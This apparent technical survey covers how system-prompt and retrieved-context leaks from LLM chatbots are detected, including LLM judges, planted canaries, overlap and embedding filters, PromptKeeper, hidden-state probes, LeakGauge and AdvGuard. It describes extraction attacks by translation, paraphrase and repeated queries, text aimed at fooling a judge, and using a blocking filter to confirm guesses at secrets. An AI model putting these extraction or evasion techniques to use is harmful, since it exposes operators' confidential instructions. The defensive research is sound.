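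The judge also reads text that an attacker can influence. Someone who can get a chatbot to disclose its instructions may also get it to add a message aimed at the judge, such as an assurance that the reply is harmless. *LeakSealer* (2025) instructs an LLM judge not to answer or engage with the content it is judging. Such a warning is easy to add, but a model may fail to follow it. It is safer to accept only two fixed labels from the judge, treat any other output as an alarm, and keep a separate check that does not follow instructions in the text, such as an exact search.

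Hiding the user's message from the judge removes one route for such text, but also removes useful context. Feng and Stiller (2026) point out in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* that a judge that sees only the output can detect protected content but can't tell where it came from. If a customer pastes a refund rule into the chat and asks for a translation, this kind of judge may report a leak even though the customer supplied the rule.

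### Planted markers

An owner can add a canary, a marker that should never appear elsewhere, to the protected text instead of trying to recognize every disclosure. To test whether private examples leak from a model's context, *ContextLeak* (2025) uses canaries made of random characters, rare words, or false facts, such as a statement that the sun rises in the west.

A random string is easy to find and almost never causes a false alarm. It works well against verbatim leaks, but a model that rewrites or summarizes the text can leave it out because it carries no meaning. The random codes in Serpa and colleagues' experiment survived translation, but those codes were the secret the attacker wanted.

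A planted fact can survive paraphrasing because it is part of the content. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes SIGIL, a method that plants unusual claims in documents to show later whether someone trained a model on those documents. One example is the claim that "lattice-based attribution" is the best approach to network security. The method still had an AUROC of 0.864 under complete paraphrasing. The paper's explanation is that a model learns the association between the ideas and not just a particular sequence of words.

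SIGIL gets that result by combining the answers to many questions, so it doesn't mean one planted claim can reliably expose one leak. An owner of 10,000 documents would plant claims in about 100 of them. *Who Stole Your Data?* (2025) applies a similar idea to theft from retrieval systems. The method adds factual statements that fit naturally into a document, then creates a question that requires both the document and the added statements to answer. A suspect system that answers correctly has probably had access to the marked copy.

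Planted facts have two drawbacks for a live detector. The detector has to recognize the fact even when it is reworded, so it needs an LLM judge or a similar model unless the fact includes a distinctive name. A false statement can also mislead the people or models meant to use the text. For example, if a shop planted a fictitious refund rule, its chatbot might apply it.

### The refund instruction again

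The table shows how several remedies would probably treat four of the replies from the earlier comparison, in which the shop wants to hide only the 40-euro limit. The ROUGE-L results are calculated, and the others are expectations based on how the methods work.

| Remedy | Paraphrase with the limit | French translation with the limit | Summary without the limit | Refusal without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
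| English sentence embeddings | Flag | Uncertain | Probably flag | Probably flag |
| Multilingual sentence embeddings | Flag | Flag | Probably flag | Probably flag |
| Translation into English, then ROUGE-L recall of at least 0.5 | Flag (0.50) | Pass (0.42) | Pass (0.17) | Flag (0.58) |
| LLM judge, asked about any disclosure | Flag | Flag | Flag | Probably flag |
| LLM judge, asked whether the reply gives the limit | Flag | Flag | Pass | Pass |
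| Random string elsewhere in the prompt | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Planted fact elsewhere in the prompt | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Embeddings capture a reply's topic but not whether it leaks the instruction. All four replies are about refunds that need a manager's approval, so their embeddings should be fairly close to the instruction's. Changing "40" to "60" in the paraphrase would make it harmless but would probably barely change its embedding. Merging would make detection worse, because Su and colleagues discard any passage with fewer than two matched sentences.

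Translating the French reply into English gives "Any refund of more than 40 euros must be approved by the duty manager", which shares five words with the instruction in the same order. This raises the reply's ROUGE-L recall from 0.17 to 0.42, still below the refusal's 0.58.

Planted markers fail because none of these replies discloses the rest of the prompt. They would help only if a customer obtained a longer passage that included the marker.

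The judge works only if its question names what the shop wants to protect, as in "Does this reply tell the customer the amount above which a refund needs approval?" If the shop asked whether a reply contained a complete paraphrase of the system prompt, as Jawad and Brunel did when they counted leaks, the judge would pass all four replies. As with the Leeds memo, the judge should also see the customer's message, in case the reply is only "Yes, that's right". An embedding filter in front of the judge needs that message too. Without it, the filter would clear such a reply, which resembles nothing in the system prompt, and the judge would never see it.

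## Can a leak be detected without comparing texts?

Some detectors use the probabilities the model assigns to words, the model's internal state before it starts to write, or similarities among a user's questions, and never compare a reply with the protected text. In tests from 2025 and 2026, such detectors were very good at distinguishing harmless questions from extraction attempts, including attempts to get a translation or a paraphrase. But a detector that runs before the model replies can only estimate whether a leak will follow. It may raise an alarm when the model discloses nothing, and it will usually miss confidential facts that the model reveals in answers to ordinary questions.

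### Does the reply depend on the system prompt?

When a reply draws on the system prompt, its tokens are usually more probable given that prompt than the tokens of an unrelated reply. PromptKeeper, the live detector that Jiang and colleagues built, relies on this difference. For each reply of n tokens, it calculates the mean log-likelihood:

M = (1/n) × the sum of ln P(token | system prompt, question, earlier tokens)

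The closer M is to zero, the easier the reply was to predict. For example, M would be −0.69 if every token had a probability of 0.5, and −2.30 if every token had a probability of 0.1.

Before launch, the operator collects replies that the model wrote with the system prompt, and others that it wrote without the prompt to unrelated questions. The software calculates M for both sets as if the system prompt had been there each time, and estimates how common each value is. For a new reply, it then calculates a likelihood ratio:

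Λ = (how common M is among replies written with the prompt) ÷ (how common M is among replies written without it)

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that is rejected only if the evidence against it is strong. The null hypothesis is usually that nothing has happened, but in PromptKeeper it is that the reply leaks. Jiang and colleagues define a leak as any statistical dependence between the reply and the system prompt. PromptKeeper clears a reply only if Λ falls below a cutoff. The operator sets the cutoff by choosing α, the share of leaking replies that may get through, which Jiang and colleagues mostly set at 5%.

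Suppose M averages −0.5 for replies written with the shop's system prompt and −0.9 for replies written without it, and that both sets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. A reply with an M of −0.6 has a Λ of about 2.7, so it looks more like a leak than a harmless reply. To let only 5% of leaks through, the test has to flag every reply with an M above −0.83, which would also flag about 36% of the harmless replies.

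The method doesn't depend on shared words, so it can in principle detect a paraphrase or a translation. It also takes little computation, because the model calculates these probabilities anyway while it writes. Measuring the gain, as Guo and colleagues did, requires calculating them a second time without the source.

### PromptKeeper against an embedding threshold

Jiang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper on two small open models, using 79 real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store. In one attack, they sent 16 extraction queries. In another, they asked ordinary questions about the assistant and had a trained model reconstruct the prompt from the answers. The table shows how closely the attacker's text matched the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, scored out of 100.

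| Defence | BLEU, extraction queries | Embedding similarity, extraction queries | Embedding similarity, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Another model rewrites suspicious queries | 23.0 | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| Instruction not to disclose the prompt | 31.9 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| Embedding threshold on replies | 8.1 | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| PromptKeeper | 1.2 | 73.1 | 85.0 |
| No system prompt at all | 0.3 | 73.2 | 83.0 |

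The last row gives the minimum against which to read the others. The attacker got an embedding similarity of 73 when there was no prompt to leak, so a score that high does not by itself indicate a leak. Under extraction queries, PromptKeeper reduced the similarity to this minimum.

The embedding threshold did worse partly because its embedding model was trained mainly on English. When the model under attack translated its prompt into French, the translation's vector was very different from the original's, so the detector did not flag it. A multilingual embedding model would probably have caught more leaks. Jiang and colleagues chose a weak one to show what happens when a detector depends on an imperfect measure of similarity. The comparison therefore doesn't show that PromptKeeper beats the best embedding detectors.

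PromptKeeper detects leaks by probability, while the researchers measured them by similarity, so the results are not circular. But a detector can easily get a low leakage score by replacing nearly every reply, so its effect on ordinary use matters just as much. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how well the replies followed the system prompt, and PromptKeeper got good ratings while keeping leakage low.

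### A test with more varied questions

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*. They ran PromptKeeper on three small open models with 50 system prompts from public collections. They used 200 extraction queries for each model and wrote about 100 harmless questions for each system prompt that fitted its task. A language model scored leakage and answer quality from 1 to 10. The table compares PromptKeeper with four defences that only add text to the system prompt.

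| Model | Leakage, PromptKeeper | Leakage, added text | Answer quality, PromptKeeper | Answer quality, added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.58 | 5.37–6.08 | 3.99 | 7.11–7.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.85 | 5.63–7.09 | 5.57 | 7.13–7.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.53 | 5.25–6.39 | 4.45 | 6.00–7.09 |

PromptKeeper more than halved the leakage on two models but made their answers much worse. On Llama 3.1 8B, which both teams tested, it made the answers worse and reduced leakage no more than the best simple defence did.

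Yang and colleagues blame false alarms. In their view, PromptKeeper needs harmless replies to have similar values of M, and the replies to their open-ended questions varied much more. In the made-up example, a wider spread would put more harmless replies above −0.83 only if their average stayed below that value. But whatever the average, no cutoff can separate harmless replies from leaking ones if their values of M overlap.

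The calibration may be an even bigger problem. PromptKeeper's sample of "leaking" replies consists of the model's answers to everyday questions when it has the system prompt, and at the 5% setting the test clears only about 5% of such replies. If a shop's normal replies resemble that sample, the detector will replace most of them with generic ones. GPT-4's good ratings suggest that this didn't happen to the same extent in the original test, but it seems especially likely for a chatbot whose replies are supposed to depend on its instructions.

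Nayan and colleagues, who built the query-based detector AdvGuard, also tested PromptKeeper. Against two automated attacks on four models, PromptKeeper allowed an exact copy of the prompt in at most 1% of cases. They did not report how it affected ordinary answers, however, so it may also have blocked many harmless ones. Their result conflicts with the leakage score of 5.85 for Llama 3.1 8B, probably because the attacks, models and scoring methods were different.

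### Detecting a leak without the original

In a separate survey, Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 live applications on six commercial platforms and counted 1,064 that leaked. They didn't have the system prompts to compare with the outputs, so they asked developers for confirmation where they could reach them. Otherwise they sent the same query ten times and looked for text with consistent content in at least seven of the replies. Two researchers then had to agree that it was a leak.

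If a model repeats the same text when asked again for its system prompt, that is good evidence that it didn't invent the text, because a model that makes up a prompt will often make up a different one next time. Repetition is weaker evidence of where the text came from. For example, the document about Claude's values that Richard Weiss extracted was real text, but it came from training, not the system prompt. An operator who has the protected text doesn't need this method, but an outside auditor may have no better one.

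### Signs of a leak before the reply begins

As a model processes its input, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Dong and colleagues tested whether the hidden states at the end of the input show that a leak is coming. They used a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability:

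risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is a vector taken from the hidden states, w holds the weights and b is a constant. Dong and colleagues trained the probe on pairs of a system prompt and an extraction query. For each pair, they collected the model's most likely reply and 16 sampled replies, and labelled the pair positive if any reply leaked the prompt, even in translated or encoded form.

In the hardest test, neither the system prompts nor the queries appeared in the training data. The AUROC was 0.936 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.928 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.904 for Qwen 2.5 32B. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this test had only 336 pairs, built from eight unseen attacks. Its 0.936 is also slightly optimistic, because results on the same pairs guided the choice of layer. The other two models used a layer at about the same relative depth, so their results are better evidence.

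Every pair in this test contained an extraction query, so the probe was separating attempts that could succeed from those that would fail. This is harder and more useful than separating extraction attempts from ordinary questions.

Another test mixed seven attacks, in which the attacker asks for a translation or an encoding, with 16 normal questions for each system prompt. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

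| Method | Recall | Precision | False alarms, of 3,850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.8 | 0.451 | 1.000 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.4 | 0.659 | 0.924 | about 56 |
| LLM judge | 0.995 | 0.754 | about 333 |
| Linear probe | 0.891 | 0.910 | about 90 |

The probe missed about one susceptible pair in nine, while the judge missed almost none but raised nearly four times as many false alarms. The comparison is not quite even, because the overlap detector and the judge had 16 replies to each attack and succeeded if they flagged any one of them, which helped their recall. The probe may also have been trained on some of the seven attacks, which probably came from the collection that supplied its training data.

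The internal signs appear to be real. Yang and colleagues found a related one in attention, which determines how much each new token draws on earlier ones. Many developers instruct the model to keep its system prompt secret. In successful attacks, the model gave this instruction less weight relative to the attacker's query when it produced the first token of its reply. That could explain why such instructions often fail. The analysis covered ten system prompts on small models, and it is stronger evidence of an association than of a cause.

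### The probability of announcing a leak

Standard software for running models doesn't usually give access to hidden states. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, developed a detector called LeakGauge that needs only token probabilities. It works as follows:

1. The software adds a short sentence to the end of the input.
2. The model processes the input and the sentence, which gives a probability for each token of the sentence, but writes nothing.
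3. A tiny neural network with fewer than 500 parameters turns the logarithms of these probabilities into a risk score.
4. If the score is low, the software drops the sentence and the model answers normally, reusing the work it has already done on the input.

Zhang and colleagues compared two versions. The content-based version adds the first 20 tokens of the protected text to test how readily the model recites it. The behaviour-based version adds a fixed sentence that contains none of the protected text, in which the model says it will give its system prompt.

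Both versions were tested on 11 open models, from 8 billion parameters up to Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion. On unseen system prompts and attacks, the behaviour-based version had an AUROC between 0.944 and 0.991, and the content-based one between 0.813 and 0.962. When the added sentence was a remark about planning a weekend trip instead of the announcement, the AUROC fell by 0.178 on average but stayed above chance.

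The difference between the versions grew when the system prompts were in other languages. Zhang and colleagues trained both on English and tested them on Llama 3.1 8B with translated system prompts:

| Language of the system prompt | Content-based | Behaviour-based |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.923 | 0.975 |
| Spanish | 0.825 | 0.952 |
| Japanese | 0.647 | 0.983 |
| Chinese | 0.662 | 0.974 |
| Arabic | 0.719 | 0.985 |
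| Korean | 0.714 | 0.954 |

The content-based version still used the English opening, even though the model now had a Japanese prompt. A real operator would use the Japanese opening, so the content-based version's drop to 0.647 is partly a result of the experimental setup. The extraction queries also stayed in English. The table therefore shows that the behaviour-based version works whatever language the protected text is in, but it does not cover attackers who write in Japanese.

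In another experiment, closer to the problem of reworded leaks, Zhang and colleagues trained the detectors only on requests for a verbatim copy and tested them on requests for the content in some other form. When the prompts and attacks were both absent from the training data, the average AUROC across the 11 models was 0.829 for the content-based version and 0.939 for the behaviour-based one. The behaviour-based version scored at least 0.988 on eight models but about 0.78 to 0.80 on the other three, and the content-based version did better on two of those three. Training on requests for reworded content raised the behaviour-based average to 0.995, so an operator should include such requests in the training data.

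Zhang and colleagues also compared LeakGauge with other detectors on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained or configured the detectors on one collection of attacks and tested them on another.

| Detector | F1 | Attempts caught at a 5% false positive rate | Added time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, a small text classifier, with extra training | 0.870 | 85.4% | 5 ms |
| LeakGauge | 0.983 | 96.3% | 10 ms |
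| Linear probe of Dong and colleagues | 0.987 | 94.7% | 71 ms |
| LLM judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 0.932 | – | 2,155 ms |

LeakGauge and the linear probe were about equally accurate. The probe took seven times as long, mostly because the serving software didn't give access to the hidden states, so the probe had to run on a second copy of the model. A company that adapted its software to provide that access could avoid much of the delay. The judge ran on a remote service, so its two seconds include network time. Even without that time, a judge has to generate an answer, which LeakGauge doesn't need to do.

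In a stress test against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, a single LeakGauge detector missed most leaks. Two detectors with different sentences caught many more, but not all.

### Patterns across many questions

Someone who fails to extract a prompt will often try again with a similar query. AdvGuard, the detector by Nayan and colleagues, checks each query separately and also looks for these repeated attempts.

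A small classifier first scores each new query and blocks any that score above 0.8. If the query passes, the software turns it into a vector and finds the most similar earlier query from the same session. It links the two if their cosine similarity is above a threshold calculated from 10,000 harmless queries. Repeated attempts at the same goal grow into a cluster, while unrelated questions mostly stay separate.

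The software adds up the similarities of all the links in each cluster. Once a cluster has 30 queries, a statistical test checks whether its total is unusually high compared with the other clusters. A high total alone proves little, because a customer who revises the same letter many times also produces similar requests. A neural network therefore examines how the links are arranged. It can distinguish a chain, in which each query builds on the last, from a star around one query, even though four links of 0.8 add up to 3.2 in both.

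Nayan and colleagues mixed queries from four attack methods into ordinary traffic, with one attack query for every nine harmless ones. AdvGuard caught between 91.1% and 100% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. In three sets of longer conversations, the classifier alone caught 69% of the attack queries, and adding the clusters raised this to 100%.

Nayan and colleagues also compared AdvGuard with Prompt Guard 2, which caught only about 35% of the queries from one attack method. But they had trained AdvGuard for this task and used Prompt Guard 2 without extra training. Zhang and colleagues found that, at a 5% false positive rate, extra training raised the share of attempts Prompt Guard 2 caught from 33% to 85%, so much of AdvGuard's lead may come from specialization. Detectors for related problems also transfer poorly. A leading detector for prompt injection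 (hidden instructions meant to take over a model) caught only 38% of Yang and colleagues' extraction queries.

The clusters are useful against automated attacks, which can send hundreds of variations, but much less useful against someone who succeeds quickly. If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of success, an attacker has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once within 30 attempts, before AdvGuard examines the cluster. Until then, protection depends on the classifier. The method also assumes that all of an attacker's queries belong to one session, and Nayan and colleagues tested it only in English.

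### Access to the model and changes to the prompt

Who runs the model largely determines which of these detectors an operator can use. Many companies use a model through a provider's service and receive only text, sometimes with a few of the probabilities.

| Detector | What it needs | After a change of system prompt | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptKeeper | Probabilities of the reply's tokens | New calibration | New calibration |
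| Linear probe | Hidden states | No retraining needed in tests | New training |
| LeakGauge | Probabilities of an added sentence's tokens | No retraining needed in tests | Usually new training |
| AdvGuard | The user's queries, grouped by session | No change | No change |

A provider such as OpenAI could run any of them on its own models. A shop that rents a model could run only AdvGuard without the provider's help. Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities with a separate open model when the real ones are unavailable, but they didn't test this.

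PromptKeeper is hardest to use when the text changes. An office assistant, for example, retrieves different documents for each question, so PromptKeeper would have to estimate both sets of replies again each time. If the application switches among a few fixed prompts, the operator can calibrate for each in advance. For prompts that change freely, Jiang and colleagues propose using a smaller model as a stand-in, which would also need testing.

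The other two internal methods work well on new prompts but depend on the model. When Dong and colleagues applied their probe to the layer just below the one it was trained on, its AUROC on unseen prompts and attacks fell to between 0.29 and 0.57. LeakGauge sometimes transfers between related models, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.97 for several pairs from the same family, but its performance on some other pairs was close to chance. Either detector will probably need retraining after a model update. This need not take much data, since 128 labelled examples were enough to train a fairly accurate probe.

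### Failed attempts

LeakGauge and AdvGuard learn to separate extraction attempts from harmless requests, regardless of how the model replies, so they also flag attempts that the model would have refused. This does little harm in a live service, because the person was trying to extract the prompt and loses only a refusal. But the number of flags can't measure leakage on its own, because it could be the same for a model that never leaked and one that always did.

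The linear probe is better in this respect because Dong and colleagues trained it on outcomes. However, a pair counted as positive if even one of its 17 replies leaked, so a perfect probe would still flag some replies that disclosed nothing.

One experiment suggests that LeakGauge's score partly reflects whether the model is about to leak. Zhang and colleagues calculated the average difference between the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B before leaks and before failed attempts. Adding this difference to the hidden state for other inputs generally raised both the LeakGauge score and the amount of protected text in the replies, and subtracting it lowered both. The experiment doesn't show how accurately the score separates leaks from failed attempts.

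False alarms on harmless requests are more serious. Zhang and colleagues wrote 550 harmless requests that resemble extraction attempts, such as asking the model to split an email into numbered paragraphs without changing its wording. The standard version of LeakGauge flagged 5.6% of them on Llama 3.1 8B and 22.2% on GLM-5.2, a much larger model. When the added sentence described the user's request instead of the model's reply, the rates were 8.9% on Llama and 9.6% on GLM, and LeakGauge caught more of the real attempts.

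Those requests all concerned text that the user had supplied. The harmless questions in the main experiments were about general knowledge, which makes them easy to tell from an attack. Neither set represents a customer who asks a shop's chatbot for the refund rules. That question is legitimate but also concerns the chatbot's instructions, so a shop should test this kind of detector on such questions before relying on it.

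### Leaks through ordinary questions

LeakGauge, AdvGuard and the linear probe all check the input, and their training examples either label ordinary questions as harmless or leave them out. These detectors therefore haven't been trained to flag a customer who works out the refund limit through ordinary requests.

PromptKeeper is the only one of the four that tests the reply itself, and it gave partial protection. In the ordinary-question attack on Llama, the reconstructed prompts had an embedding similarity of 90.9 without a defence and 85.0 with PromptKeeper. The similarity was 83.0 when the model had no system prompt, so PromptKeeper achieved three quarters of the possible reduction. On Mistral 7B, it achieved a little under 60%.

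This protection has a drawback that better calibration can't remove. If a detector replaces every reply that follows the refund rule with a generic one, the rule stays secret, but the chatbot can't apply it.

The same limit applies to retrieved documents. LeakGauge detected attempts to extract them about as well as it detected attempts to extract system prompts, with an AUROC of at least 0.965 on unseen documents and attacks. That would help against someone who tries to copy a company's files through its office assistant, but not with the memo about the Leeds shop, because a sales assistant who wants to book a holiday in April asks an ordinary question and only the answer is confidential.

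## How should a detector be tested and set, and what should follow an alarm?

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If 1,000 of a million requests are extraction attempts, and a detector catches 96.3% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other requests, about 98% of its alarms will be false. An operator therefore has to set the threshold for its own traffic and choose a response that does little harm when the alarm is false. The choice of response also matters because refusing to answer can confirm what the operator wanted to hide.

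### Building the test

A good test includes several leaking versions of each protected text (a copy, a light edit, a paraphrase, a translation and a summary), along with harmless replies that resemble them as closely as possible. For the shop, the leaking reply "Refunds over 40 euros need the duty manager's approval" could be paired with the harmless "Larger refunds need the duty manager's approval". The two share a subject and most of their words, so a detector that separates them must be responding to the figure. The harmless replies should also include refusals, correct applications of the rule, and translations of text that a customer pasted in. General-knowledge questions are too easy. Zhang and colleagues used them as the harmless cases in their main tests of LeakGauge, the detector behind the 96.3% figure, so those tests don't show how it would treat customers who ask about the shop's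 own rules.

People should decide which replies are leaks without knowing what the detector decided. In Wang and colleagues' study of summaries passed between agents, the labellers didn't know which experimental condition had produced an output. The outside labellers also received six hidden control items to check their attention, and the researchers left disputed cases unresolved instead of counting them as harmless. The researchers fixed their LLM judge's threshold in advance, which prevents tuning it to the test but doesn't make the threshold right for new material.

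A detector must be tested on both prompts and attacks that are new to it. Zhang and colleagues held out 30% of each. They also tried a simplified detector that used only the probabilities of the last 20 tokens of the input. On Llama 4 Scout, it had an AUROC of 0.983 on familiar prompts and attacks and 0.986 on new prompts, but only 0.557 on new attacks. Without the test on new attacks, it would have looked excellent. For the same reason, a detector needs a separate test on new languages.

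A test must measure leaks independently of the detector's own score, or a zero leak rate may be circular. It should also measure whether the answers remain useful. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, summaries passed through three agents in turn, and the later summaries sometimes lost both the secret and the rule about it. Fewer final outputs then leaked, although the secret was no better protected.

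### Why one score is not enough

A pooled score depends on how many leaks of each kind the test contains. The table shows made-up results for a detector that relies mostly on shared wording.

| Kind of leak | Leaks in the test | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 140 | 139 | 99% |
| Paraphrase | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Translation | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Summary | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| All | 200 | 161 | 80.5% |

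The detector misses 17 of the 20 translations, even though its overall recall is 80.5%. If the leaks in real traffic were 20% verbatim, 40% paraphrases, 30% translations and 10% summaries, the same detector would catch only about 49% of them. Attackers can also change the mix by asking for whatever kind of reply the detector misses. One detector in the PAN contests did well overall but missed most of the summarized text.

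Each group also needs enough cases. If a detector catches all 20 translations in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, since a detector with that miss rate would catch all 20 about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the same calculation, showing that the false positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

### When attacks are rare

The share of alarms that are real depends on the detector's recall R, its false positive rate F, and the share p of requests that are attacks.

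precision = p × R ÷ (p × R + (1 − p) × F)

If 1,000 of a million requests are attacks, a detector with a recall of 96.3% raises 963 true alarms. With a false positive rate of 5%, it also raises 49,950 false alarms on the other 999,000 requests. Its precision is therefore 963/50,913, or about 1.9%. The same detector would have a precision of 95% in a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, so a published precision means little unless the proportion of attacks in the test is also reported.

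Even these 963 alarms only identify attacks, which would not necessarily have caused leaks. If the model would have refused nine out of ten of the attacks anyway, only about 96 of the 50,913 alarms would have prevented a leak.

The table shows the effect of a higher threshold. Zhang and colleagues report LeakGauge's recall only at a false positive rate of 5%. The other rows are illustrative, based on the assumption that the scores of attacks and harmless requests follow two bell curves with the same spread.

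| False positive rate | Attacks caught, of 1,000 | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 963 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | about 865 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | about 634 | 999 | 39% |
| 0.01% | about 387 | 100 | 79% |

Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 5% catches 98 more attacks and adds 39,960 false alarms, or about 400 for each extra attack. That is worthwhile only if a missed attack harms the owner more than 400 false alarms do. It probably isn't worthwhile if an alarm blocks a customer's answer, but it may well be if an alarm only triggers another check that takes two seconds.

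Operators can estimate precision by labelling a random sample of the alarms. To estimate recall, they have to send test attacks of their own, because only about one in 25,000 of the requests that the detector cleared would be a missed attack, which is too few to measure by reading that traffic.

### A second check

A detector that uses little compute can pass its alarms to a slower, more accurate one. Suppose all 1,000 attacks would succeed, and the second check is an LLM judge as accurate as the one Dong and colleagues tested, which caught 93.3% of leaks and wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless replies. The judge would confirm about 899 of the 963 true alarms and about 2,450 of the 49,950 false ones. Precision would rise from 1.9% to 27%, but the operator would miss 64 more attacks.

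The judge that Zhang and colleagues compared with LeakGauge took about 2.2 seconds per request. Over a million requests, running it only on the alarms would add about 30 hours of waiting in total, compared with about 600 hours if it ran on every request, and most users would notice no delay.

This calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. The harmless requests that the first detector flags are the ones most like attacks, so the judge will probably misclassify them more often than other harmless requests. If the judge wrongly confirmed a quarter of them, the precision would be under 7%. An operator should therefore test the judge on cases that the first detector has flagged, not on ordinary traffic.

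People can't review 50,913 alarms, which would take about 850 hours at a minute each. An operator also shouldn't suspend an account after one alarm, because with a 5% false positive rate, an innocent customer who sends 20 requests has a 64% chance of triggering at least one, if the errors are independent. SecureFlag recommends logging attempts and limiting how fast a user can send requests, which slows down repeated probing. Both do less harm to an innocent customer than a suspension.

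### What a blocked reply reveals

If a detector blocks replies that are close to the protected text, users can infer that a blocked reply was close. Someone who already has a guess at the text can therefore use the detector to check it. Services that refuse to give dangerous instructions don't have this problem and can refuse openly, because the refusal doesn't contain the instructions.

Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with an email-writing assistant whose system prompt contained a word limit. They changed their detector, PromptKeeper, so that it returned nothing when it detected a leak. The assistant then gave no answer when a reply mentioned a number near the real limit, and answered normally when the number was further away. The missing answers revealed the approximate limit, even though no reply disclosed it. Changing the detector's threshold did not solve the problem.

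Short facts are the most exposed, because someone guessing them has few plausible values to check. The shop's refund limit, for example, is probably a round number below a few hundred euros. A two-page prompt is much harder to guess, but a filter that reacts to short pieces of it lets someone confirm it one piece at a time.

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, had earlier found the same problem in filters that block copies of training data. If such a filter is perfect, any run of tokens that the model writes is not in the protected collection. The researchers gave GPT-Neo models a filter that blocked 20-token runs from the training data, and added to its index 1,000 private encryption keys that the models had never trained on. By testing which continuations the filter suppressed, they still recovered about 90% of the keys, with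 an average of roughly 340,000 queries for each.

The leak came entirely from the filter. A company that loads a list of its secrets into a detector may therefore expose secrets that its model never had. A limit on the number of requests would help against an attack that needs hundreds of thousands of them, but not against someone checking a few possible refund limits. For passwords and keys, matching only the complete string should also help, because a correct guess at the first part would get no reaction, but the filter would then miss partial disclosures.

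Detectors that compare queries across users can also reveal what those users submitted. Debenedetti and colleagues studied a defence for image classifiers that rejects any image too similar to one that any user has already submitted. By submitting images themselves, they could tell without error which of 2,000 images other users had sent. AdvGuard avoids this problem by comparing queries only within a session. It also never uses the protected text, so blocking a query can't confirm a guess about that text.

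### Answering without the secret

When PromptKeeper detects a leak, it discards the reply and has the model answer the same question with a dummy system prompt that contains only general instructions. The user should then be unable to tell whether the first reply leaked anything.

Jiang and colleagues made the dummy prompt by asking the model to write a system prompt for a general chatbot. They then adjusted its length by hand to match the real one, because they knew of no reliable way to automate this. With this version, the email assistant repeated every number in the test, including numbers near the real limit. These replies disclosed nothing, even if they contained the secret figure, because a model without the secret would have repeated any number it received.

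Replacing text is not enough by itself. MemFree, a filter that swaps a blocked token for another, also gives the user an answer instead of a refusal, but it swaps only when the text is in its index. PromptKeeper's replacement is safer because it comes from a model that doesn't have the secret in its context. Protecting training data the same way would require a second model that had never trained on the protected text, which would be expensive.

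The remedy works less well when users expect the assistant to behave in a particular way. If the shop's chatbot normally answers under its own name and follows the shop's rules, a generic answer about refunds will stand out, and the user may realize that the detector reacted. Generating a second reply also takes extra time, which a patient user could measure. The email demonstration doesn't test either problem, since a general chatbot can repeat a sentence as well as a specialized one. An operator should compare the replacement replies with normal ones in both content and timing.

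### Checking a reply while the user reads it

If a chatbot streams its replies, displaying each word as the model produces it, a detector that waits for the complete reply is too late to stop a leak. A detector that checks replies therefore has to work on unfinished text. Detectors that check the request instead, such as LeakGauge, avoid this problem because they finish before the reply begins.

A filter that looks for five-word matches needs to delay the output by only four words. The software displays a word only once it has checked every five-word run that includes it, so no part of a matching run reaches the screen. A paraphrase has no fixed length, so a detector that compares meaning needs at least a whole sentence. Holding back one sentence at a time causes a short delay, but the detector can still miss a fact that only becomes clear from two sentences together.

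Jiang and colleagues propose running PromptKeeper repeatedly as the reply grows, with a slightly stricter threshold for these partial checks. As soon as PromptKeeper detects a leak, the model continues the same reply with the dummy system prompt instead of the real one. The extra checks need almost no computation.

More checks also mean more chances for a false alarm. If each check had an independent 1% chance of one, a reply with 20 checks would have an 18% chance of at least one. The real figure would be lower, since successive checks cover much of the same text. Early checks are also less reliable, because PromptKeeper averages over the tokens so far, and early in a reply there are few. If tokens varied independently, the average over ten tokens would vary about three times as much as the average over 100. The switch also can't take back words that the user has already read, so stopping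 just after a secret two-digit number doesn't protect it.

### Keeping secrets out of the prompt

OWASP argues that system prompts should not contain secrets or access rules. It treats disclosure of the prompt as a symptom of an earlier design mistake, such as putting a database password in the prompt or letting a language model decide which users may change records. OWASP recommends that ordinary software hold the credentials and check permissions, because its decisions are predictable and can be audited. Where an AI agent's tasks need different levels of access, it recommends using several agents, each with only the access its task requires.

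SecureFlag gives the example of a support chatbot whose prompt contains an internal code for premium customers. Anyone who learns the code may be able to pose as a premium customer. If the company checked premium status in its account system instead, the code would be useless to an outsider.

The 2026 edition of OWASP's list extends this advice to all hidden context. According to SC Media, OWASP warns against making such context the only control on who may do what. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* strengthens the case, reporting that a model's answers can reveal statistical signs of a secret it never states, and that an attacker can use these signs without manipulating the model.

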